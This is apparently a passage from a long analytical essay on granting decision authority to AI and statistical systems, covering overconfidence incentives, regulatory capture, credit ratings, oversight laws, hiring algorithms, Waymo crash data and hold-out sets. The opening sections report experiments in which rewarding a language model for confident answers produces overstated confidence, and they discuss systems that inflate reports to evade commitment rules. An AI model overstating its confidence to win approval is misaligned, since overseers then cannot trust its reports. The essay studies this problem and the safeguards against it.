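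The largest effect size in the main Qwen experiment, 5.35, is much weaker evidence than it appears. It compares overconfidence on tasks below the threshold with overconfidence on tasks above it. When Lovén and colleagues selected answers at random, with no reward, the effect size was even larger, at 6.47. The model was overconfident on hard tasks even without a reward. They also warn that treating every answer as a separate observation inflated the figure. The 41 percent rise in Brier loss is better evidence, because that rise disappeared when answers were selected at random.

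Even that result is nearly guaranteed, because a program that gives extra points for high confidence will tend to select confident answers. Nobody trained the model on the combined reward, so the experiment does not show whether a model would learn to overstate its confidence. Lovén and colleagues acknowledge this and leave it to future work, along with tests on much larger models. They had first asked the model to state its confidence in words, but it stated 100 percent confidence for 93 percent of the selected answers, whether or not they were correct.

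### Commitment and role separation

Lovén and colleagues identify two solutions, both of which give up full autonomy. The first is commitment. The organisation decides beforehand which tasks the system may do alone, sends the others to a capable person or a stronger system, and enforces the arrangement so that the system cannot get around it by inflating its reports. Useful work still gets done if whoever takes over is competent. The benefit shrinks if reviewers merely approve whatever they receive, so this solution depends on the human skills that heavy use of the system may erode.

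The second is role separation, in which one model chooses the action and another, the critic, reports the confidence. Developers reward the critic only for accuracy, so it gains nothing from approval. The critic needs the same information as the first model. Its errors matter most near the threshold, where a small mistake can let an unsafe task through. Tasks that the critic blocks go undone unless the organisation adds someone to take them over.

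The proof for role separation assumes that developers can score the critic on every task, including those it blocks. This held in the experiment, where every answer could be marked. In a hospital or a live computer system, a blocked action may never have an outcome. A critic scored only on approved tasks would do best by blocking everything except near-certain successes, for the same reason that the forecaster in the first example did best by getting treatment A rejected. Developers would have to carry out or simulate some of the blocked tasks to prevent this.

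### Which systems have the incentive

These results apply to people who earn more for certain reports and to AI systems that developers train or select on such rewards, but not to a model fitted only to past data. A risk score built from the hospital's silent test was fitted to a fixed set of records, and no version of it could improve its fit by changing how those patients were treated. Its training therefore did not favour reports that lead to a particular decision. The score may still be wrong, and its forecasts may change outcomes once the hospital uses it.

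Retraining such a model on newer records need not create the incentive either, because each round treats the latest outcomes as fixed. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that the stable forecasts retraining can reach are honest. If there are several, the starting point determines which one retraining reaches, so training does not select the one with the best score.

Even if every model is fitted only to past data, an organisation can reintroduce the incentive by trying several in live use and keeping the most accurate, as the bank in the earlier example might. Leaving accuracy out of the reward does not solve the problem. Lovén and colleagues point out that the usual methods of training language models on human preferences contain no scoring rule, and that people tend to prefer confident-sounding answers, so nothing in that reward limits how far the model overstates its confidence.

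## Do institutions stop checking a system they depend on?

An organisation that finds its forecaster exaggerating can change the reward, and a regulator can require it to. But both must be willing to find fault with a system they may rely on every day.

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation because it protects them from competitors, and that regulators tend to end up serving the companies they oversee. Economists call this regulatory capture. Institutional capture is a broader term for when a body that should judge a system, such as a regulator, hospital board or court, depends too much on the system or its supplier to judge it independently. It can happen without lobbying or bribery.

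### How dependence builds up

Suppose health insurers decide to pay for intensive monitoring only if one company's software puts the patient's risk of deterioration above 20 percent. A hospital now needs the score to get paid, so it will keep buying the software even if its own doctors predict deterioration better. A rival company may sell a more accurate score, but hospitals can't use it to claim payment, and the rival runs out of funding. The hospital also employs a statistician who compares the scores with outcomes. Since the comparison can no longer change what the hospital buys, managers cut the post, and the statistician goes to work for the supplier, which still needs someone who can test the scores.

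Each of these decisions is reasonable for whoever makes it. But if a regulator later asks whether the software still works, the people who could answer work for the supplier, and there is no alternative to buy. Replacing the software has also become more expensive. If the cost rises from $200,000 in the first year to $5 million in the tenth, a board that weighs the harm against that cost will tolerate 25 times as much harm before it acts.

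As with the accountants who forgot their routine tasks, managers might not notice the loss while the output holds up. An essay published by Social Europe in 2026 argues that they also have little reason to look for it, because cutting posts saves money in this year's budget, while the lost judgement becomes a problem for someone else years later. The essay gives no data on how often this happens.

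### Credit ratings

Credit ratings are the best-documented case of an advisory system that gained authority through rules. John Moody began publishing simple grades for railroad bonds in 1909, and investors could follow or ignore them. US regulators started building ratings into their rules in the 1930s and did so much more often from the mid-1970s. In 1975, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) let securities firms hold less capital against bonds that approved agencies rated highly. A high rating then made a bond cheaper for these firms to own, whether or not anyone believed the rating.

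Partnoy (1999), in *The Siskel and Ebert of Financial Markets?*, says the agencies gained a "regulatory license", meaning that a private company, rather than the regulator, determines what a legal rule permits and can charge for it. He uses the idea to explain why the agencies became more important and more profitable even though, in his view, their ratings became less informative. In October 1998, for instance, the credit quality of most bonds fell sharply, yet most ratings stayed the same.

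The usual reply is that ratings track defaults, and Partnoy accepts that they do. He cites a study of 1900 to 1943 in which 10 percent of the debt in Moody's top grade defaulted, compared with more than 40 percent in a much lower grade. But he thinks the correlation comes more from late corrections than from foresight. An agency that cut a rating only after a company had announced heavy losses would have a good record just before defaults, but its ratings would not have helped someone who bought the bond a year earlier. The early Epic sepsis model had a similar weakness, because much of its measured accuracy came from scores recorded after doctors had begun to act.

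Downgrades can also help cause the defaults they predict. When two agencies downgraded a $1.1 billion Chrysler debt issue in 1991, the company's interest costs rose by $38 million a year. So, as with the bank's self-fulfilling forecasts, a match between ratings and defaults could reflect accurate judgment, the effects of the downgrades, or both.

Hill (2004), in *Regulating the Rating Agencies*, disputes Partnoy's account and argues that potential competitors and the threat of tighter regulation still limit how careless a rating agency can be. But Hill accepts that new agencies face considerable barriers to entry, which correspond to the rival losing its market in the hospital example.

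Ratings may instead be inaccurate because the companies issuing bonds pay for them. An agency that rates harshly may lose the customer, with or without the SEC's rule. The large agencies moved from charging investors to charging issuers in the early 1970s, shortly before that rule, so timing alone can't separate the two explanations.

*Rating Agencies in the Face of Regulation* (Opp, Opp and Harris) models the two working together. To illustrate the mechanism with invented figures, suppose 100 companies each need to raise $100 by selling a bond. Half the bonds are worth $103 and half are worth $93, but investors can't tell which is which. They will pay only the average, $98, so no company raises enough. For $50, an agency can find out which bonds are good. It gives those 50 the top rating and charges each issuer its whole $3 gain, for a profit of $100. If it skipped the investigation and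 gave all 100 the top rating, investors would again pay only $98 and no issuer would buy a rating.

Now suppose a rule makes any top-rated bond worth more to regulated investors.

| Extra value of a top rating under the rule | Agency's profit if it investigates | Agency's profit if it gives every bond the top rating |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $100 | Nothing to sell |
| $4 | $300 | $200 |
| $8 | $500 | $600 |

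Once the extra value passes $6, the agency earns more by investigating nothing. Investors know that the bonds are worth $98 on average, but they will pay up to $106 because of the rule. The regulator relied on ratings to keep bad bonds out of regulated portfolios, but its rule has created demand for worthless ratings. Issuers pay for ratings in every row, so in this example their payment corrupts the ratings only once the rule makes an uninformative rating worth buying.

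Such rules do harm when they give a rating too much authority, but Opp and colleagues also found that they can make ratings more informative. If the investigation cost $200, for example, the agency would not investigate without a rule, but it would if the rule added $2 of value.

After credit rating agencies gave very high ratings to risky mortgage investments in the lead-up to the financial crisis of 2007–08, Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which required federal agencies to remove references to ratings from their rules. Partnoy (2017), in *What's (Still) Wrong with Credit Ratings?*, argues that this failed. Some rules still referred to ratings, and regulated institutions went on following them mechanically, which Partnoy calls "regulatory stickiness". A new SEC office inspected the rating agencies every year and found many failures, but its reports did not name the agencies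 responsible, so none lost its reputation. However, Partnoy is defending his own theory, and investors might also have kept using ratings because they found them a cheap and convenient summary.

The history of ratings differs from the hospital story in two ways. First, the supplier did not always want the authority. In 1995, a senior Moody's executive described the use of ratings in regulation as a "chronic sickness" in the business, which fits poorly with Stigler's picture of an industry seeking favourable rules. Second, the people able to contest the ratings never disappeared. Large investors had more sophisticated methods of their own, and anyone could look at credit spreads, the extra interest that investors demand for holding a riskier bond. A hospital has no such market price to compare with its risk score. Partnoy wanted regulators to use spreads instead of ratings, but even with this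 evidence publicly available, regulators found it hard to withdraw the ratings' authority.

### Paying for human attention

An organisation that expects its people to stop checking a system might limit the system's authority to keep them alert. In *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) worked out when this would benefit the organisation.

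In their model, an organisation has to choose among several options without knowing which are good. An AI finds out with probability E and then recommends the option that is best for the organisation. An employee finds out with probability e, which depends on effort, but prefers a different option that gives the organisation only a share α of the best option's value. The best option for the organisation, in turn, gives the employee only a share β of what their favourite would. Whoever has authority uses their own information if they have any and otherwise follows the other's recommendation. If neither knows anything, the organisation does nothing. Counting the best option as 1, the organisation can expect

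E + (1 − E)αe if the AI decides, and αe + (1 − e)E if the employee decides.

If the AI decides, the employee's effort matters only when the AI has failed, so the reward for effort is proportional to 1 − E. An employee with authority also gains by replacing the AI's choice with their own favourite, so the reward is proportional to 1 − βE. Since β is at most 1, employees with authority work at least as hard as they would if the AI decided. Athey and colleagues compare slacking off when the AI decides to falling asleep at the wheel.

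The table uses one of their cost functions, under which e equals 1 − E or 1 − βE, with the invented values α = 0.8 and β = 0.5.

| Chance that the AI finds out (E) | Employee's chance if the AI decides | Value to organisation | Employee's chance if the employee decides | Value to organisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (no AI) | 100% | 0.80 | 100% | 0.80 |
| 25% | 75% | 0.70 | 88% | 0.73 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.70 | 75% | 0.73 |
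| 75% | 25% | 0.80 | 63% | 0.78 |
| 90% | 10% | 0.91 | 55% | 0.85 |

An AI that finds the answer half the time leaves this organisation worse off than having no AI, whoever decides, because the loss from the employee's reduced effort exceeds the AI's contribution. Leaving authority with the employee is better until E reaches about 67 percent. An organisation committed to letting the AI decide would prefer a less reliable AI whenever E is below 37.5 percent. If employees keep authority, the organisation might choose a biased AI, since employees work harder to avoid recommendations they dislike. However, a better AI always benefits the organisation if employees' preferences differ enough from its own or if their effort responds only weakly to the AI.

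The model covers a single decision, so it describes attention rather than the slow loss of skill. It also assumes everybody knows E. An organisation that can no longer measure the AI's accuracy could not tell which row of the table applied to it.

### When nobody pays for shared knowledge

In that model, the organisation is itself harmed by its employee's inattention and can take that into account. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, consider harm to everyone else. A doctor who works through a hard case learns about that patient and adds a little to what medicine knows about the disease. The doctor's reward comes almost entirely from treating the patient, so an AI that gives good advice about the patient removes most of the reason to work through the case. Other doctors then lose what that work would have added to general knowledge.

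The model measures general knowledge by its precision, X, which is high when the community's estimates are close to the truth. From one period to the next,

1/X(next) = 1/(X + λIe) + Σ².

Here e is each person's learning effort, I is the size of the community that pools its findings, λ is how much a unit of effort contributes, and Σ² is how fast the world changes. If Σ² is 0.1 and nobody makes any effort, a precision of 10 falls to 5, then to 3.3, as knowledge goes out of date.

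In the model, general and personal knowledge are complements, and personal knowledge is useless without general knowledge. When general knowledge shrinks, people gain less from learning about their own case, so they make less effort and general knowledge shrinks further. Whether it collapses depends on the elasticity of effort, ε, which is the percentage by which effort falls when the reward for it falls by 1 percent. When the stock of general knowledge, X, is small, the effort needed to maintain it is proportional to X², while the effort people choose is proportional to X to the power ε/2. If ε is above 4, chosen effort falls faster than required effort as X shrinks, and a small stock of general knowledge shrinks to zero.

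At an elasticity of 4, effort responds strongly to the reward, and a 10 percent fall in the reward would cut effort by about a third. Below 4, more accurate AI still lowers the stock of general knowledge, but it settles at a positive level. Above 4, a community with plenty of knowledge can keep it only until the AI's accuracy passes a threshold, after which knowledge collapses from any starting point.

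Under a technical condition, welfare rises with the AI's accuracy up to some level and then falls, approaching zero as accuracy grows without limit. The result depends on assuming that personal advice is useless to someone without general knowledge, but drivers can reach their destination by following satellite navigation without understanding the map. The assumption seems more natural for advice that a person has to interpret than for a system that acts automatically, though the automatic system would still need a source of general knowledge.

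Acemoglu and colleagues conclude that a regulator could improve welfare by adding noise to AI recommendations, after a temporary ban if knowledge has already fallen too low. The MIT Stone Center, which published the paper, presents this as a possible policy in its summary. The right amount of noise would be hard to set. In very large communities, the best accuracy approaches 1/a of the collapse threshold, the level of accuracy that destroys general knowledge, where a describes how steeply the cost of effort rises. Collapse is possible only when a is below 1.25, so the best accuracy is more than 80 percent of the threshold. A regulator who overestimated the threshold by a quarter would set accuracy above it.

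Better pooling of what people learn is a safer remedy because, in the model, it always raises welfare. But it may matter who does the pooling. In *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues found that replacing several specialised AI aggregators with a single global one worsens learning on at least one subject. This is another reason to worry when rival sources lose their funding.

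The collapse model is purely theoretical. In *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, Kallel and El Louadi (2026) note that it has no estimate of how sharply people cut their effort. They also object to its assumption that AI can't produce general knowledge. Acemoglu and colleagues relax that assumption in an extension covering fields such as mathematics, where AI systems can make discoveries and computers can check them. General knowledge then never falls to zero, but more accurate personal advice still reduces it. In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects that the model has no overlapping generations and no differences in what people want, and argues that including them would change its conclusions about stability.

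The most relevant data come from Stack Overflow, a public site where programmers answer one another's questions. The number of questions fell by about a quarter, relative to comparable sites, in the six months after ChatGPT's release. Programmers may have stopped working through problems, or they may now do so in private chats and company documents. Kallel and El Louadi note that it's impossible to tell which from activity on one site. They also cite workplace studies in which AI made people more productive. If those people use the time saved to work on harder problems and share what they learn, general knowledge could grow.

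### Rules that keep a person involved

Legislators have mostly taken the simpler approach of requiring a person to oversee the system. The EU's AI Act of 2024, for example, requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems.

Ben Green argued in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that such policies rest on an untested assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively. If they can't, a policy can do harm, because it lets an agency adopt a flawed algorithm and point to the overseer as the safeguard. When something goes wrong, the agency can blame the overseer, who had little chance of preventing it. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) take up this critique in *Humanwashing* and compare the phrase "human in the loop" to misleading environmental advertising.

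They add that the law can encourage token human involvement. Some protections in the EU's data protection regulation apply only to decisions based "solely on automated processing", so an organisation might avoid them by having someone approve each output. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this gap in 2023 when it ruled that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it.

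Wilson and colleagues also describe a review of more than a hundred studies by Vaccaro and colleagues. On average, people and AI together did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Together they did worse than the AI alone where the AI was better than the people, and better than the people alone where it was not. Wilson and colleagues infer that improved models may lead to poorer outcomes, but the review doesn't establish that. Suppose an AI improves from 70 to 90 percent correct, and a doctor using it improves from 78 to 85. The doctor using the AI is now less accurate than the AI alone, but patients still get better decisions than before.

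Oversight rules can be justified even if people don't improve the average decision. Someone with real power to refuse can stop a rare disaster, as the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov did in 1983 when he declined to report a false warning of American missiles. Overseers who sometimes disagree with a system also preserve evidence about its accuracy, as judges do when they release defendants whom a risk score would have jailed. In Athey and colleagues' model, people who keep authority also make more effort to learn.

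A person who approves everything provides none of these benefits. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno, 2026) lists time, information, incentives and enough mental engagement as what an overseer needs to contest a system. A rule would meet much of Green's objection if, rather than requiring only a signature, it required an agency to provide these and to test whether its overseers catch planted errors.

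### Does AI destroy institutions?

Hartzog and Silbey make a much broader claim in *How AI Destroys Institutions*. They call current AI systems "a death sentence for civic institutions" such as the rule of law, universities and a free press, even when people use the systems as intended. By institutions, they mean the shared norms and values that guide a field such as law or medicine, not the organisations, such as courts and hospitals, that put them into practice. They argue that AI weakens institutions in three ways: people hand over tasks and lose expertise, automated decisions hide rules that people used to debate and revise, and working with machines replaces the relationships through which colleagues learn to disagree and cooperate.

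Hartzog and Silbey quote an opposing view from Chris Schmitz and Joanna Bryson, who think AI could make bureaucracies more transparent. Schmitz and Bryson's conditions are that identifiable people remain accountable, that staff can verify that the system works, and that organisations do not use AI where it would undermine their legitimacy or their care for the public. Hartzog and Silbey reply that organisations under pressure to save time and money will not keep to such conditions. The history of credit ratings gives their reply some support, because regulators did not fully carry out a change that Congress ordered.

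Their stronger claim, that even the best use of AI does serious damage, has much less support. They argue that accurate AI harms an institution by making its staff less skilled and that inaccurate AI harms it through errors, so no result could count against the claim. They cite a survey in which 42 percent of people who received poor AI-generated work thought less of the sender's trustworthiness, but people might react the same way to poor work that a colleague had written unaided. They also say that AI can only look backwards and rarely produces original ideas, although AI systems have already found new mathematical results. They say little about degrees of authority. A court that had to obey an AI risk score would lose its judges' disagreements with the score, but a court that only consulted it would not.

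There is very little direct evidence that AI systems capture the bodies meant to judge them. Even on the simpler question of how far individuals let AI decide for them, Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno report that most studies measure intentions or self-reported use rather than what people do when a decision matters. To trace capture, researchers would have to follow an institution for years and record whether it still tested the system, whether it could still manage without it, and where the system's critics had gone.

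Some of the AI systems described earlier are counterexamples. Many US hospitals depend on Epic for their patient records, yet researchers at the University of Michigan used their own hospital's data to publish damaging results about Epic's sepsis model. An outside evaluation of Wisconsin's dropout warnings was also critical. Both systems were advisory, and independent researchers could get the outcome data for both. These cases are unrepresentative, because outsiders cannot publish a critical study of a system that only its supplier can test.

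## When does authority add to knowledge?

An advisory system gets evidence about an option only if someone chooses it. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* describes a large pilot of a tool that recommended employment programmes for job seekers. Researchers randomly chose which caseworkers could see the recommendations, but the caseworkers largely ignored them, so the pilot could show little about whether the recommended programmes worked. If the tool had assigned people to programmes itself, its designers could have learned whether those programmes worked.

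Authority can also produce outcomes that human decisions had kept anyone from observing. New Jersey moved in 2017 from judges' discretion toward algorithmic risk assessment, and the same paper reports that pretrial detention has since fallen by 67 percent. Other reforms may explain much of that fall, but the courts can now observe whether many defendants who would once have waited in jail return for their hearings.

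### Trying an option that looks worse

Exploitation means choosing the option with the best current estimate, and exploration means choosing a different one to learn about it. Suppose a delivery company always sends its vans on route A, where half arrive on time. A new road, route B, is equally likely to be good, with 80 percent of vans on time, or bad, with 10 percent on time. The average for B is 45 percent, so A is the better choice for any single trip. If software only suggests trying B, each driver has a reason to refuse, and nobody learns whether B is good.

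Software that controls the routing can send the first 10 of 100 vans along B. If B is good, about 8 of the 10 arrive on time, the software sends the other 90 the same way, and about 80 of the 100 are on time. If B is bad, about 1 of the 10 is on time, the software sends the other 90 along A, and about 46 of the 100 are on time. These totals average 63, compared with 50 if every van takes A. The trial loses an average of half an on-time arrival, and each later trip gains an average of 0.15 on-time arrivals, so the trial is worthwhile if at least four more trips follow it.

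Authority makes this trial possible but doesn't guarantee it. Software that always picked the route with the higher estimate would choose A forever, as the drivers did. Automatic cut-offs for bail or loans work this way. A human manager with authority over the drivers could also run the trial, so the benefit comes from exploring, not from automation as such.

### Hiring as exploration

*Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025) studied 88,666 applications for business and data analysis jobs at a Fortune 500 company. Recruiters rejected about 95 percent of applicants without an interview, and the company hired only about 10 percent of those it interviewed.

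Li and colleagues built two algorithms to choose whom to interview. Neither copied the recruiters' choices. Both learned from the results of past interviews, estimating the chance p̂ that the company would hire an applicant after interviewing them. The supervised algorithm picked the applicants with the highest estimates. The exploring algorithm added a bonus for uncertainty:

score = p̂(x) + 1.96 × B(x).

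B measures how unusual an applicant's record, x, is compared with the records the algorithm has learned from. Li explained this bonus in an MIT Sloan article by saying that "you never know if you don't try". With only one feature, B would be the applicant's distance from the average, in standard deviations, divided by the square root of the number of past cases. Someone two standard deviations from the average would have a B of 0.2 after 100 cases and 0.04 after 2,500, so the bonus shrinks as data accumulate.

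The researchers trained both algorithms on applications from 2016 and 2017. They then had the algorithms choose whom to interview from 39,947 later applications, with the same number of interviews as the recruiters had granted.

| | Recruiters | Supervised algorithm | Exploring algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of those selected whom the company would hire | 10% | 32% | 27% |
| Share of those selected who are Black or Hispanic | 9.4% | 4.2% | 24.3% |
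| Share of those selected who are women | 34% | 41% | 38% |

The exploring algorithm favoured applicants with unusual records, and Black and Hispanic applicants were rare in the training data. It was not programmed to favour any group. When Li and colleagues removed race, ethnicity and gender from its inputs, the Black and Hispanic share of its selections fell to 14 percent, which was still above the recruiters' figure.

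Li and colleagues had to estimate the algorithms' hire rates, because the company never interviewed many of the people the algorithms chose. They gave extra weight to interviewed applicants who resembled those choices. As with the bail records, this method fails if recruiters acted on something important that the data leave out, but these recruiters saw little beyond a standard form. The company also assigned applications to recruiters at random. If recruiters had been spotting quality that the data leave out, the people whom strict recruiters interviewed should have done better than those whom lenient ones interviewed, but they did not.

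The exploring algorithm's hire rate may be lower because it gives up some hires in order to learn, but Li and colleagues saw no sign that either algorithm learned during the 16 months they studied. Neither had any authority, so each could update only on those of its picks whom the recruiters had also interviewed. In Li and colleagues' example, an algorithm that selected 50 theatre majors for interviews might get results for just 5.

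They therefore ran a simulation in which Black applicants became steadily stronger until the company would have hired every one it interviewed. The exploring algorithm detected the change much sooner than the supervised algorithm, which had been selecting so few Black applicants that it received little evidence of their improvement. The supervised algorithm did eventually catch up. Real applicants would never change that drastically, so the simulation demonstrates the mechanism but doesn't show how much a company would gain.

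The study also depends on people at the later stage, since it measures an applicant's quality by whether the company's interviewers wanted to hire them and they accepted. Li and colleagues had performance ratings for only 180 of the people hired, too few to tell whether the algorithms found better workers. An algorithm that chose whom to interview could keep learning from the interviewers' decisions, but one that also made the final choice would need another measure of quality, such as job performance.

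### Driving without a driver

When a human driver takes over from a self-driving car, the company can't observe what the car would have done. If the driver brakes because a crash looks likely, for example, the company has to estimate in simulation whether the car would have braked in time. Without the driver, the company finds out, although other people on the road bear part of the risk.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, reports that its cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. They were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. That is 82 percent fewer, or 841 fewer crashes over the whole distance. Crashes with serious injuries or deaths were 95 percent lower. With a human in charge, no number of miles could have measured these rates directly. (The cars can still ask a remote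 worker for information in confusing situations, so the figures describe cars with that help.)

Waymo counts its crashes regardless of fault and weights the human figures toward the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury rate, because people fail to report about 32 percent of injury crashes to the police. Crashes in which an airbag inflated were also 82 percent lower with no such adjustment, so the adjustment doesn't explain the result. But the human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, so the comparison doesn't show that the cars are safer than a sober, attentive person. Waymo says it has driven too few miles to judge deaths separately.

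Outsiders can check much of this, because federal rules require companies to report such crashes and the government publishes the reports. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* describes an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety covering about 50 million miles. It found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo, 68 percent fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers. The study used different data, so the two percentages are not directly comparable, but both show a large advantage for the cars.

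Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets, because its cars had driven too little on freeways. On November 11, 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the cars from freeways as "an imminent hazard to public safety". Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that cars had repeatedly driven into active work zones, and that a widely shared video showed one trying to pass police who were holding back traffic. Waymo then stopped freeway rides in every market, its second such halt of the year. *Fortune* reported that, according to Waymo, nobody was hurt.

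Waymo also learned from these failures by letting the cars act, but they are a weaker argument for authority than the crash record. A trained driver on board would have seen the cones and taken over, and the takeover would have revealed the error. A company has to stop intervening to learn how often its cars crash without intervention, but it can learn that they misread work zones while a driver is still on board.

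The ban covers driverless testing as well as rides, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). In EconoTimes' *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction* (2026), Waymo says testing with trained specialists will continue. The company can therefore still find out whether its cars enter closures, but it cannot add to its driverless freeway record in California until the state lifts the ban.

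The crash comparison also requires people to still be driving in the same cities, which is easy to overlook while driverless cars are rare. If driverless cars replaced nearly all human drivers, Waymo could still count its own crashes just as accurately, but it would have to compare them with old records of human drivers' crashes in different traffic.

### Statistical rules against expert judgment

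If experts add little to a good statistical rule, an organisation loses little by letting the rule decide. Recht (2025) reviews nearly a century of evidence that experts do add little in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*. In the 1920s the sociologist Ernest Burgess scored prisoners seeking parole in Illinois on 21 facts, such as age, type of offence and work history, giving one point for each favourable fact. One of the 68 men with at least 16 points committed another crime, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than 5 points.

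Burgess then compared his score with the opinions of two prison psychiatrists. Predictions that a man would keep to his parole were right 86 percent of the time for the score, and 85 and 80 percent of the time for the psychiatrists. Predictions of a violation were right 51 percent of the time for the score, and 30 and 51 percent of the time for the psychiatrists. The psychiatrists could also answer "uncertain", while the score gave a prediction for everyone.

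The psychologist Paul Meehl collected such studies in a 1954 book, and later reviews reached much the same result:

| Review | Predictions compared | Rule clearly better | About equal | Expert clearly better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grove and colleagues, 2000 | 136 | 46% | 48% | Under 6% |
| Ægisdóttir and colleagues, 2006 | 48 | 52% | 38% | 10% |

Recht argues that the rule wins almost by definition, given how Meehl set up the contest. There must be only a few possible outcomes, the data must be machine-readable, the expert and the rule must have the same data, and they must be judged by their average scores. Among people with identical data, let q be the share who have the outcome. The group's average score depends only on q and the prediction, so the best prediction depends only on q. Under the Brier score, the best prediction is q itself.

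If 30 percent of a group of prisoners with identical files reoffend, a forecast of 30 percent for each has an average squared error of 0.21. An expert who has no further information but says 10 percent for half of them and 50 percent for the rest has an average squared error of 0.25. A rule can estimate the group's reoffending rate from past cases, and it will do well as long as new cases resemble them.

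Meehl accepted that an expert may have information that a rule doesn't include. His example was a professor who goes to the cinema on 90 percent of Fridays but has just broken a leg. He proposed counting how often experts are right when they say that a case is different, and ignoring them if the rule does better. Experts can fail that test, as in a study cited by Li and colleagues in which companies made worse hires when managers overrode an algorithm's suggestions.

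But Meehl's count requires experts who still make exceptions and someone to record the results, so it stops once decisions are automatic. The studies Recht reviews compared rules with experts who were still using their judgment, so they cannot show how either would perform after ten years of automatic decisions.

Recht supports using such rules for suitable questions but warns that they go out of date. Technology companies retrain their models constantly, while medical risk scores may stay the same for decades even though they become ineffective within years. Recht also warns that practitioners who keep deferring to their apps lose expertise. The essay does not measure that loss, and the colonoscopy studies are more direct evidence of it. Still, the two problems make each other worse, because an organisation with an outdated rule needs people who can tell that it is outdated.

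### Where erosion should be weak

Weather forecasting avoids most of these problems. A forecast doesn't change whether it rains, so a forecaster can compare the forecast with the weather without asking what would have happened otherwise. Similarly, the way software reads a scan doesn't change whether the patient already had a tumour. Whether a prediction can be checked this way depends on exactly what the system predicts. If a city let a forecast close its flood barrier automatically, it could still check the predicted sea level outside the barrier, but not a prediction of flooding behind it, because the closed barrier may have prevented the flood.

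The outcome must also become known whatever the system decides. Rain forecasts meet this condition because gauges record both wet and dry days. Tumour screening may not. If only the patients whom the software flags have a biopsy, the hospital may not discover for years which tumours the software missed. Questions in AI forecasting contests usually meet both conditions, since the answers become public and nobody acts on the forecasts.

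A third protection is to use a model whose inputs do not record human judgment. Instruments keep measuring air pressure even if meteorologists stop thinking about the weather, but a sepsis model that relies on doctors' test orders loses information if doctors wait for its alert before ordering them.

Finally, someone must be able to check the results without the skill that the system replaces. Computer-checked proofs are the clearest case, because a program verifies every step and rejects a wrong proof even if nobody present could have written a correct one. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement means what the mathematicians intended, which takes some expertise but usually much less than finding the proof.

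The table applies these four tests to five uses. The entries are judgments about typical systems, and a particular system may do better or worse.

| Use | Is the outcome independent of the prediction? | Is it observed whatever the system decides? | Are the inputs free of human judgment? | Can people check results without practitioners' skill? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending | Partly: a higher interest rate can cause default | No: only approved applicants can repay | Mostly: income and payment history | Yes: the bank sees whether payments arrive |
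| Sepsis alerts | No: an alert can lead to treatment | Partly: some definitions of sepsis depend on what staff order | Often not: orders reveal doctors' suspicions | Partly: deaths are easy to count, but diagnosing sepsis takes skill |
| Weather | Yes | Yes | Mostly: instrument readings | Yes |
| Driving | No: the car's response changes what happens | Yes for the car's own crashes | Mostly: sensor readings | Yes: injuries and inflated airbags |
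| Policing | Partly: patrols may deter crime | No: police find more crime where they patrol | No: records reflect officers' choices | Partly: residents report some crimes themselves |

Driving is easier to evaluate than its first entry suggests. When a car brakes because it predicts that a pedestrian will step out, nobody can be sure that the pedestrian would have done so. But the public mainly needs to know how often the cars crash, and Waymo can measure that without settling whether each prediction was right. A hospital could likewise count deaths among all its patients instead of checking whether each sepsis alert was correct, if it had a comparison group of similar patients without the alerts.

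A bank could narrow the one serious gap in its lending data by approving some applicants it would normally reject and seeing whether they repay. Predictive policing data has more problems. Sending patrols to neglected neighbourhoods would reveal some unrecorded crime, but the new records would still depend on whom officers chose to stop and what they chose to write down.

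## How can the evidence be kept current after authority is granted?

A bank that approves a few applicants it would normally reject risks losing money to learn about its own model. A hospital can similarly keep a hold-out group, a set of cases that staff decide without the system, so that the hospital can still see what happens when the system isn't used.

Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024) describe the procedure in *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management*. The hospital trains a model and then splits its patients into two groups. Doctors see risk scores for one group but not for the other, the hold-out group, whose members can still get every treatment. The hospital later updates the model using only the hold-out group's data. No score influenced those patients' care, so their records contain no label inversions.

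In the earlier example, 60 of 100 patients with a dangerous pattern of symptoms deteriorate under ordinary care, and 30 deteriorate if staff act on the score. If the hospital holds out 10 of the 100, then 6 of those 10 deteriorate, along with 27 of the other 90. That makes 33, 3 more than if the hospital had kept its original model and held nobody out. But the original model will go out of date, and retraining without a hold-out group led to an average of 40 or 45 deteriorations, depending on which records the hospital used.

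However, ten patients are too few to rely on. About one time in six, 4 or fewer of the 10 will deteriorate by chance. The hospital would then estimate the risk at 40 percent or less and stop treating the pattern. If it had 500 such patients and held out 50, the chance of this mistake would be below 1 percent.

In general, if a hold-out group has n cases and the event rate is p, the standard error of the measured rate (the typical size of its chance error) is

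√(p(1 − p)/n).

With 1,000 cases and an event rate of 10 percent, the standard error is 0.95 percentage points, so the measured rate will usually be between 8 and 12 percent. Halving the standard error takes 4,000 cases. A group of 1,000 patients without scores is large enough to detect a doubling of risk, but barely large enough to show whether the score helps. If 10 percent of them deteriorate, compared with 8 percent of 9,000 patients with scores, the difference is only about twice its standard error. If that difference is real, withholding the scores caused about 20 deteriorations.

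### Is it ethical to withhold a useful score?

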